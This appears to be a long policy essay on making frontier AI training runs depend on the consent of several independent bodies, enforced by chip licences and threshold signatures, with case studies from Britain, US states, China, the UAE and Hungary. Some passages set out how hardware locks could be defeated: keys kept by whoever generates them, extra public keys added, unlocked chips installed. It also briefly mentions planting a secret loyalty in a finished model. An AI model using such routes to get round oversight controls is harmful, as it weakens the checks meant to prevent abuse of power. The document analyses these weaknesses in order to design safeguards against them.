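Existing systems that require two consents give some idea of how independent a second veto holder is. To intercept someone's communications in Britain, a minister must issue a warrant and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve it. In 2024 the commissioners refused one of 3,059 targeted interception warrants and eight of 3,036 warrants for hacking devices, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) from IPCO, the office that supports them. Across all powers they refused 13 applications and asked for clarification in 93 cases, most of which they approved once the applicant supplied more information or revised the request.

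IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* attributes the few refusals to careful preparation by the applicants and rigour by the commissioners. IPCO is describing its own work, and the figures would look much the same if commissioners simply deferred to ministers. The American surveillance court's figures raise a similar doubt.

The British commissioners also depend for funding on a minister they check. The Home Secretary, who issues many of the warrants, allocated them £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4 per cent less than the year before. Their head, Sir Brian Leveson, warned that further cuts might mean fewer or shallower inspections. A president could similarly weaken a court's part in AI licensing by cutting its funding, without dismissing any judges.

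In the United States, an ordinary police wiretap needs approval from a senior prosecutor and then a judge. The Washington Times (2016) reported that judges denied none of the 4,148 requests made in 2015. They authorised 1,735 in 2025, 24 per cent fewer than the year before, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* attributes much of the drop to changes at the agencies that apply for wiretaps. The Drug Enforcement Administration had finished clearing a backlog, and Homeland Security investigators cited government shutdowns and changed priorities.

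The wiretap figures also show how a short permit can become a long one. An order lasts up to 30 days, but judges granted 1,242 extensions in the cases reported for 2025, and one federal wiretap was extended ten times and ran for 330 days. If a training permit expires every month, later consents will mean little unless the veto holders examine new evidence at each renewal.

The US Senate refuses treaties more readily than judges refuse warrants. The president negotiates a treaty, and two-thirds of the senators present must consent. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. It can also block a treaty by doing nothing. President Bill Clinton submitted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994, and three decades later the Senate had still not voted on it. Senators have their own voters and often belong to the party opposing the president, which probably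 explains why they refuse more readily than judges do.

US presidents have avoided the requirement that two-thirds of the Senate approve a treaty by making most international agreements in other forms. They have also left treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty limiting missile defences. An AI law that required several branches to agree to license a run would need to prevent both workarounds, by covering government runs under any name and by stopping the president from cancelling a permit without the other branches' consent once it has been granted.

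### What a threshold signature can enforce

Chips could enforce a concurrence rule by refusing to work without a valid licence. In the basic check described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the licence provider signs each licence with a private key, which is a secret number, and every chip stores a matching public key in memory that nobody can alter. The chip can use the public key to recognise a genuine signature but not to create one. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a licence that also contains a computing budget and an expiry date, and that the chip can check offline.

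A threshold signature gives each of *n* holders a share of the private key, and any *t* of them can jointly produce one valid signature (*FedPoP*, 2025). With three holders, setting *t* at two would enforce the two-of-three rule, and setting it at three would enforce unanimous approval.

A standard threshold signature hides which members signed. That would be awkward in government, because the public needs to know whether the court approved a run or the other two holders outvoted it. The law could require each holder to publish a separate signed decision. Alternatively, the chips could check a separate signature from each branch, as in the scheme Sastry and colleagues described.

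The branches holding the veto also need to control which model the company trains. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) leaves for future work both licences that permit only approved workloads and licences that need the agreement of several independent bodies. Without workload restrictions, the branches would approve only an amount of computing, which the company could use for a different model. According to Ansari, the security features on Nvidia's H100 that could help verify a workload do not yet cover jobs spread over several chips.

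The people who issue the keys can defeat the arrangement before it starts. *Resourced Authority* treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority. A contractor who generated the whole key on one computer before dividing it could keep a copy and approve runs alone. The holders can avoid this by creating their shares jointly, so the complete key never exists in one place. But somebody still has to put the matching public key into the chips. An official who controlled that step could add a second public key, and the chips would then accept licences the other branches had never seen.

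Updates to a chip's rules could also weaken the requirement for agreement. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips whose rules can change only when enough named parties authorise the change. But an update could also change the rules for accepting later updates, so two holders might vote to let one of them act alone in future. Changing who signs, or how many must sign, should therefore need every holder's consent, even where two are enough to approve a run.

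Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose safeguards for countries that distrust one another, including testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If somebody has tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. By the same formula, the chance is nearly 100 per cent for 30,000 devices, the number needed for a frontier run, but only 5 per cent for 50. Aarne and Petrie note that a few compromised chips may be enough for forbidden fine-tuning, and that one may be enough to steal a model. The lock would therefore protect better against a secret frontier run than against someone adding a secret loyalty to a finished model.

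Whoever controls the data centre can also install chips that have no lock, and a government could build a whole site from them. To detect this, the court or legislature would need inspectors who can enter government data centres without the president's permission and count the machines.

### Silence, deadlock and emergencies

Two holders who disagree are deadlocked, so the law has to specify whose decision stands. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four votes to pursue a case, so when its members divide by party, it usually takes no action against the accused. Three holders under a two-of-three rule can tie only if at least one of them doesn't vote.

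In hardware, silence works as a refusal because a missing share contributes nothing to the signature. A law that counted silence as consent would need a technical means of completing the signature, such as an escrow agent that released a spare share after the deadline, but that agent would become another target for capture. It would be safer to send the application to a judge if the agency missed its deadline, so that a president who had captured the agency would gain nothing by delay.

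In an emergency, stopping a run should be easier than starting one. Any one holder should be able to halt a run that looks dangerous, but the halt should lapse after a week unless a second holder confirms it, and nobody should be able to reimpose it on the same facts. No holder should be able to start a run alone, since it is hard to imagine a disaster that only an unapproved training run could prevent. Britain has a comparable rule for urgent warrants, which can take effect at once but need a commissioner's approval within three working days.

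Officials may also stretch the definition of an emergency. IPCO had to intervene because a growing number of requests for communications data, such as records of who called whom, carried a priority grade meant only for urgent operational needs. An AI law should require holders to publish how often they use the emergency procedure and how often a second holder confirms the halt.

Replacing a holder is simpler legally than cryptographically. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the head of the agency and give that share to an ally the same day, though he could not do this with a judge's share. When a holder leaves, the group can create new shares without changing the public key, which matters because one design that Ansari reviews wires that key permanently into the chip. But unless former holders destroy their old shares, any two of them could still sign a licence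 under a two-of-three rule.

All the holders must also see the same evidence. In 2023 the British Foreign Secretary denied Leveson certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and Leveson did not get them until September 2024. Leicht writes that a recent US executive order has the National Security Agency define which models fall under the authority of national security officials, and that the government plans to classify those designations. If one agency chooses what the others may read, all three signatures may reflect only that agency's judgement. A holder denied a relevant document should be able to stop an approval until it receives the document. An agency that withholds evidence while trying to refuse a run should lose its vote.

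### A lawful sequence for the United States

The American constitution does not allow the simplest version, in which each branch holds a share of the key. *Chadha* and the airports case prevent Congress or its members from holding a veto. The D.C. Circuit went further in 1993, when it held that two officers of Congress could not sit on the Federal Election Commission even without votes. Judges have more freedom, since *Mistretta v. United States* (1989) let federal judges serve on a commission that writes sentencing guidelines. But deciding whether a particular company may train a model looks more like executive work, and the present Court might not let judges vote on it inside an agency.

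Congress could instead have each branch act in turn, in its ordinary role. Congress would first write the criteria into a statute. Mark and Scher explain that since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear authority from Congress for an agency to decide a question of major economic or political significance. They have no doubt that AI licensing is such a question. Courts also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Precise criteria would therefore help the law survive a challenge and leave the president less room to use pretexts.

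Mark and Scher also want the law to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If a company that met the criteria had a right to train, a judge could more easily protect it from selective refusal.

Suppose a developer applies on 1 March. The agency has until 31 March to publish a finding on whether the run meets the criteria, and a court then becomes involved in one of three ways:

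- If the agency wants to stop the run, it must ask a judge for an order, and the company can oppose it.
- If the agency approves the run, rivals and a public advocate have until 10 April to challenge the decision before training starts.
- If the agency has not answered, the company can ask a judge to declare that it meets the criteria.

A president who had captured the agency would still need a judge's agreement to refuse a run, or to approve one if somebody challenged the approval. With the same invented 0.2 chance that the court is captured, his chance of success would be 0.2 in either case, compared with 0.36 under the two-of-three rule. But if there were only an even chance that anybody would challenge a wrongful approval, his chance of getting one through would rise to 0.6. An advocate who could bring such challenges would therefore matter a great deal, although American courts might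 not accept one who had suffered no concrete harm. The drawback of this sequence is that a captured court could overrule an honest agency.

Congress would vote again whenever the licensing power came up for renewal, perhaps every year. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute thresholds at least that often. A president could veto the renewal, but he could not use that veto to favour one company, because once the power lapsed the same rule would apply to that company and its rivals. Congress should still make the restrictions on government runs permanent, so that he cannot free his own projects by letting the law expire.

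Mark and Scher warn that agency rulemaking may be slower than progress in AI. Congress could reduce the problem by writing the deadlines and court procedure into the statute and leaving only technical tests to the agency. The agency would still have to give reasons for changing those tests, and companies could still sue over them.

### Whether delay helps foreign rivals

Opponents of concurrence can argue that a foreign developer will keep training while an American one collects consents. In the sequence above, an unchallenged approval would take 40 days. A developer with $10 billion of idle chips would lose about $220 million during that wait, and one that trained two models a year would wait 80 days a year. Applying early would avoid much of this loss. A court challenge would add more time, so judges would need strict deadlines too.

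Mark and Scher argue that requiring approval would strengthen American competitiveness, because developers could not hand valuable models to rival countries. This is a reason to control the release of a model's weights, but it does not resolve the complaint about slower training. The harm from a delay depends on how far ahead American companies are. Losing 40 days matters much more to a company with a month's lead than to one with a year's.

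The objection is strongest against unanimous approval, which blocks more than a quarter of harmless runs in the illustration. A government worried about foreign rivals could use the staged sequence with shorter deadlines and pay for more reviewers. It should be wary of letting the president skip the court whenever he says a rival is catching up, because arguments about readiness gradually ended civilian custody of nuclear weapons.

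Leaving the decision to the executive also causes delay, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June 2026. Leicht expects companies to need official permission increasingly often and to find the answers hard to predict. A fixed review might take longer than a quick official decision, but a company would know when to apply and when to expect an answer.

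## States and provinces as a check on the national government

The agency, court and legislature that might share a veto over AI training all belong to one national government, and one party can dominate all three. American states have their own voters, police and prosecutors. They also control much of what a data centre needs, so they can obstruct a developer without new powers over AI.

### What a state can withhold

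| What the state controls | What it can do | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Land use, mostly through towns and counties | Refuse a building permit or limit a site's size | None |
| Water and air quality | Refuse cooling water or a permit for gas turbines | Little, unless it revokes a permit |
| Electricity | Delay a grid connection, or cut power in an emergency | Could interrupt it |
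| Company law | Set conditions on a reorganisation, or ask a court to dissolve the company | Slow and indirect |
| Criminal law | Prosecute executives for fraud, bribery or hacking | Slow and indirect |

Most state and provincial powers over data centers concern the building. A permit may limit its noise, water use and power demand, but it does not restrict what software runs there, and the same machines can serve customers one week and train a model the next. The power to cut off electricity comes closest to a veto over a particular training run. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*, notes that a Texas law passed in 2025 requires new large customers to accept being cut off in an emergency. However, this applies only to grid emergencies, and a site with its own generators could keep running.

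States can regulate the developer itself through company law. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI reorganise its business after it agreed, among other conditions, that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. The committee belongs to OpenAI, so neither state gained a veto. A company that dislikes its home state's rules can also reincorporate in another state, as Tesla did in 2024 when it left Delaware for Texas.

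### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the main Texas grid, and a halt to new connections until the audit was complete. More than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres, had asked for 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. Kern reports that the state's regulator expects much of that demand never to appear.

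Developers had to disclose their owners, financing, expected power and water use, and plans to limit noise, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). None of these disclosures concerned what the machines would compute. But the threat of refusal did produce answers. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that only 28 of 377 firms replied when regulators merely asked about water and power. By 5 November, with connections at stake, 93 per cent of 465 projects had responded.

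The order had large gaps. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that it might not cover about 50 counties outside the main grid, or sites that generated all their own power. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing data-centre permits, which gas turbines need. Within days the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects, according to two campaign groups that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary said the agency had approved no permits.

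Abbott lost re-election on 3 November, and the agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November. Accounts differ on why the reviews resumed. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* says the grid operator had completed its audit, but La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, reprinted from the Texas Tribune, says it had only finished gathering information about effects on communities. The full findings were due on 10 December. The first permit after the pause appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January and has promised her own moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules.

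Texas shows that a state can halt construction quickly and that a governor can do it by letter. A governor who knew who owned each project could favour his allies' applications as easily as a president could.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

Local voters were more consistent, favouring new limits on data centres in 40 of the 41 measures they decided in ten states on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other counts include as many as 45 measures, with opponents of data centres losing one or two.

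The most common rule, especially in the Midwest, capped a site's power demand at 25 megawatts. Other communities adopted short moratoriums, often of 180 days, or gave residents a vote on large projects. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* reports that more than 78 per cent of voters in Sunbury, Ohio, backed a 25-megawatt limit that blocks a $2 billion Amazon project.

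A 25-megawatt cap would still allow a large training run. If each H100 chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a site at the cap could power nearly 18,000 of them. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in a little over five months, compared with three months for 30,000 chips. The cap would stop a campus like the one in Abilene, Texas, which had reached about 618 megawatts by September.

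These limits mostly affect future data centers. State law often protects projects that already have their permits, and *Data Centers on the Ballot* predicts that existing sites will face less new competition and command higher rents. Local opposition might therefore help the company with the most computing power stay ahead, and so increase the risk of a corporate power grab.

### When federal law overrides a state

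Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a rule known as preemption. But Congress cannot make state officials carry out federal law. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it extended the principle to legislatures, holding that Congress could not forbid states to authorise sports betting.

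Congress could not order Texas inspectors to enforce a federal veto over AI training, or order a state legislature to approve data centres. It could send federal inspectors, offer states money to cooperate, or regulate the companies directly. A federal law could, for example, give licensed developers the right to build data centres despite local bans.

*Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983) shows how a state can keep some control even where federal regulation is extensive. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Electricity companies argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power. The Supreme Court agreed that radiation safety was a federal matter but upheld the ban because California gave an economic reason. The state said that without somewhere to put the waste, plants might become unexpectedly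 expensive or have to close.

If Congress comprehensively regulated the safety of frontier training, courts might divide responsibility for data centres in the same way. A state could still refuse a data centre because it would raise electricity prices or exhaust a reservoir, but not because the model trained there might help somebody build a biological weapon or seize power. Congress has passed no such law, so this limit does not yet apply.

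The ruling also leaves room for states to hide their motives. The Court accepted California's economic reason and declined to look for another. In 2019 it upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, although the mining company said the state's real concern was radiation. A town could probably defend a 25-megawatt cap by pointing to electricity prices, even if many of its voters feared AI, but a state would struggle to defend a cap that applied only to sites training models using more than 10^26 operations.

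### What state AI laws require

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from using models internally. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that provision. Illinois has a third law, SB 315. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the three laws as sharing core requirements.

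None of the three appears to let a state official stop a training run or a release. California came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and would have let the attorney general sue over an imminent threat to public safety.

Reports on how AI companies use their own models internally could matter in a power grab, since a company planning one would probably not release its best model. A president who controlled the federal regulator could not stop a state attorney general from reading those reports.

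### Attempts to override those laws

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would create federal emergency stop orders. Section 9 would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules on how people use AI.

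In return, the bill would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal transparency and audit rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A president could not order the attorneys general to drop a case.

Section 9 does not mention state licences or stop orders. A state that created either could argue that the measure fell outside the three listed areas. A developer would answer that Congress had chosen a single national procedure for stopping models and that a state veto would obstruct it. The outcome would be uncertain until a court ruled.

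The clause may change before then, because Trahan's rewrite of the bill would let more protective state laws survive. In June, she and Obernolte had released a much broader draft that would have blocked state laws for three years if they regulated how developers build models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers also opposed the three-year block.

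OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts the approach the states have developed and then overrides their laws on the same frontier risks. The Commerce Department's testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. States would keep control of electricity and environmental policy, so they could still obstruct the construction of data centres, but the plan would give no government a veto over models.

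President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. His executive order of December 2025, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement that conflicting state laws must give way. An executive order or policy statement cannot override a state law by itself, because only valid federal law can do that and Congress has not given the president this power.

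A state finds it much harder to restrain a company that has the federal government's lawyers on its side, and lawsuits may be enough to weaken a state law without a ruling. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. In August the department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A new Super Intelligence Task Force has since taken over the earlier group's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

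### Favoured projects and punished companies

Suppose a president wants a loyal company to build a huge training site. A state that opposes the project can refuse it land or water, which gives other opponents time to organise. But the company needs only one willing state. Even if each of the 50 states independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing (an invented figure), the chance that all of them would refuse would be only about 0.5 per cent.

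Investment makes a willing state easier to find. In November, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, sided with the industry. Of 430 voters, 325 rejected new hurdles for large projects, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). The mayor of the town of about 940 people had said its $3 billion data centre would bring in $1.65 million in taxes by 2028. But technology companies and their allies lost almost everywhere else, even though they outspent local campaigns nationwide by about 100 to 1, by an opposition group's estimate quoted in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

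States run by the president's own party may also give way to him. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers of models above 10^26 operations. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill failed in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in a primary and plans to try again. Abbott, also a Republican, paused data centres despite Trump's enthusiasm for them, so state Republicans can break with the president when voters are angry enough.

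A president can sometimes avoid needing state permission by using federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. State zoning generally does not apply to federal land, although the Supreme Court held in 1987 that California could require a private company mining on federal land to get environmental permits. Oak Ridge also gets its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation whose directors the president can dismiss.

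Federal emergency powers could weaken some states' control of electricity. In May 2025, eight days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to keep running, and then renewed the order. The law it used also covers temporary grid connections, so a president might claim that a favoured data centre needed one. A court could reject the claim, but perhaps only after the data centre had been training AI models for months.

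States can give only limited help to a company that the president has punished. They can provide land and power, buy its products and support it in court, which might keep it solvent while it sues. They cannot give the consent that a federal licensing law requires or unlock chips that need a federal certificate. Presidential pardons do not cover state crimes, so the threat of state prosecution might make an executive or engineer hesitate to help with an illegal plan. Federal officials, however, are usually immune from state prosecution when they reasonably carry out lawful duties.

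### Germany's unused reactor

Germany gives its states, the Länder, a larger role in administering federal law, but the federal government can instruct them in certain fields, including nuclear power. This arrangement led to a long dispute over a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The reactor was largely complete by the mid-1980s, but the state government had turned against the project and withheld the remaining permits.

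In 1988 the federal environment minister formally instructed North Rhine-Westphalia on how to handle the application. The state challenged him, and in 1990 the Constitutional Court ruled that it had to obey even if it considered the instruction wrong. Under *Printz*, an American state could have refused. Although it had won the case, the federal government abandoned the reactor in March 1991, after it had stood idle at great expense.

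It could do so because the operator still needed permits after the building was finished. Few American states have comparable power over a completed data centre. A state that wanted it could require an operating permit that expired every year. Basing renewal on water and electricity would be safest, since a court might treat the safety of the models as a federal matter.

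## Countries without separation of powers

In many countries, the head of government can overrule courts, legislatures and state governments, so none of them can hold part of a veto over AI training. The government can still use the veto against companies, often faster than a democracy could, because no judge will delay an order to stop a training run. But nobody inside the country can prevent the ruler from using the veto for their own benefit.

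How much this matters depends on the country. China has a single ruling party and its own frontier AI companies. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a monarchy where American companies are installing large numbers of AI chips. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's elected government took over the bodies meant to check it. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, gave China 9, the UAE 18 and Hungary 65 in its 2025 report.

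### What the Chinese state can already stop

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, control what companies offer to the public. A company with a chatbot that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed a filing. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore do not require consent for a training run or cover a model that a company keeps for itself.

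The state can reach such a company in other ways.

| What the state can stop | Who decides | How it works, or a recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | CAC and its provincial offices | Security assessment and filing |
| A new data centre | The national planning commission and its provincial counterparts | Construction cannot start until the project passes an energy review |
| Chip purchases | CAC, the planning commission and customs | In September 2025 the CAC reportedly told large companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for China |
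| Foreign deals | The commerce ministry and the planning commission | In January 2026 the ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls this "state steering" and argues that a government with so many tools has little need to seize a company. Such a government could make a private developer work like a national asset through procurement, partnerships with state firms and control over access to computing power. The article predicts harsher measures only in conditions such as a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, or an indispensable company resisting guidance. Even then, it suggests Beijing would begin with tighter licensing and compulsory government access, because formal seizure could drive away the engineers who make the company useful.

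Chinese agencies bargain with one another. The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures on its own in April 2023. In July, seven agencies, including those responsible for industry and science, issued a more lenient final version. It added the exemption for unreleased models and softened a requirement that companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data.

Provinces compete too, mainly to attract data centres. In July 2025 Xi Jinping, China's leader, asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A company that falls out with one province may be welcome in another, but no province can protect it from Beijing, because the party's central leadership appoints the people who run the provinces.

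A company in China cannot expect much help from the courts either. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then the country's chief justice, told judges to reject judicial independence and the separation of powers as mistaken Western ideas. The legislature abolished the presidential term limit the following year by 2,958 votes to 2. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, publicly criticised financial regulators. Within two weeks, officials halted Ant's share offering, worth about $35 billion.

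A Chinese executive who planned to seize power with AI would therefore face a state that could cut off his chips and electricity and arrest him on the same day, if it learned of the plan. He might also find it harder to get disloyal systems into the army than an American executive would. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are as deeply involved with the military as some American ones. Chinese military tenders have mentioned DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download those and run them without the company's help.

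### The campus near Abu Dhabi

The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. Its national assembly can advise on laws but cannot block them, and the country has no legal political parties.

During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a 26-square-kilometre AI campus near Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt project. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, leads the campus project. Sheikh Tahnoun is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. When the partners announced Stargate UAE, they said G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

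At the end of October 2026, everything beyond the first gigawatt of the 5-gigawatt UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi was still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The first chips had arrived by May, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Two buildings of 100 megawatts each were enclosed within about a year of the announcement, an executive at the data-centre builder Khazna said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). These 200 megawatts were expected to start operating in the last quarter of the year, according to an industry report covered in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*. The whole country had about 476 megawatts of data-centre capacity in operation.

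Even the first 200 megawatts would be enough for frontier training. They could power about 143,000 H100 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in roughly three weeks, and newer chips would be faster.

The Emirati government could stop such a run without a licensing law. The National reports that state-backed bodies plan the country's power stations, transmission lines and much of its electricity demand together, and that two of them are building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres. Officials could cut the electricity or the network cables within minutes. They could also detain staff, or occupy the buildings and take the chips.

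Taking the models is harder if the operator encrypts them and keeps the decryption keys abroad. The government also has an interest in how operators secure their data centres. Its head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, says in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) that data centres must be secured "as sovereign assets", and that protection must extend to every vendor with remote access. This is sensible advice against hackers, but officials who supervise an operator's remote access would also learn how it could lock its machines, and might be able to stop it.

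A government veto offers little protection against a corporate power grab in Abu Dhabi, because the man who controls the leading AI company also helps run the state. His relatives would have to restrain him. Nothing suggests that he plans to turn on them, but relatives have deposed Gulf rulers before, as the emir of Qatar's son did in 1995.

### What the American licence terms require

American export rules still require a licence for advanced AI chips going to the UAE, but exempt the organisations most likely to buy them. The main exemptions date from July 2026 and appear in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

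| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and xAI, and their subsidiaries | No |
| G42 and its cloud business Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Other companies | Yes, unless the US Commerce Department approves them |

The exemption applies only if everyone who will use the chips is on the approved list. To stay on the list after April, G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* describes the application process. Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and judges each case by American security interests and the applicant's record of compliance.

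A second rule, in force since 19 November, targets Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. Linked sites count as one data centre. If a data centre will not identify its customers, the rule presumes the exporter knows that the data centre is over the limit.

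These terms are meant to keep American technology away from China. Reuters reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to the technology. Older bans on certain weapons and intelligence uses still apply. But according to its published explanation, the July rule sets no condition on what the Emirati government trains or how it uses AI on its own population, and it lets the armed forces receive chips without a licence. According to Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*, the UAE is the only country in its new export group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes.

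### How Hungary captured its media regulator

An elected leader can gain control of a licensing body without abolishing it, by having his party choose its members. In Hungary in April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won about 53 per cent of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite any law. That summer parliament created a new media authority, whose Media Council would award broadcasting licences. In October it elected the council's five members, all nominated by Fidesz, to nine-year terms.

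In September 2020 the council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a Budapest station critical of the government, because the station had broken reporting rules. Other stations that had committed similar breaches kept their licences. A court upheld the refusal, and Klubrádió went off the air in February 2021, though it continued online.

The government treated friendly media owners more leniently. In November 2018 they donated more than 470 newspapers, websites and broadcasters to a single foundation. The competition authority would normally have reviewed such a merger, but a government decree exempted it by declaring it to be of strategic national importance. A government with a veto over AI training could likewise treat friendly companies more leniently than critical ones.

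Hungary's Media Council was formally much like the independent commission an AI reformer might design. Its members had long terms and did not take orders from ministers. But long terms protect whoever gets appointed, and the council's members were the governing party's nominees.

Freedom House lowered Hungary's score from 76 in its 2017 report to 65 in 2025, and reclassified the country from free to partly free in 2019. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that measures democracy, has classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning that its elections were not fair enough to qualify as democratic.

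Voters nevertheless removed Orbán in April 2026. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority of its own, so it could change the laws that Fidesz had passed. With a smaller majority, Magyar might have had to govern alongside appointees with nine-year terms whom he could not replace.

Hungary's history shows that an elected government can use captured regulators for more than a decade and still lose power, as long as it needs people to vote for it. Hungary had no frontier data centres for Orbán to control, so its history cannot show whether controlling one would have kept him in office.

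### Whether an unchecked ruler gains anything from a key

A ruler who can already jail a company's chief executive, cut off the company's electricity and ignore the courts seems to gain little from a licensing law. If the danger of a veto is that it will help somebody escape legal limits, that danger doesn't apply to a ruler who faces none.

Even a ruler without legal limits depends on the officers and officials who carry out his orders, and they are usually the people most dangerous to him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, about two-thirds, while popular uprisings removed 32.

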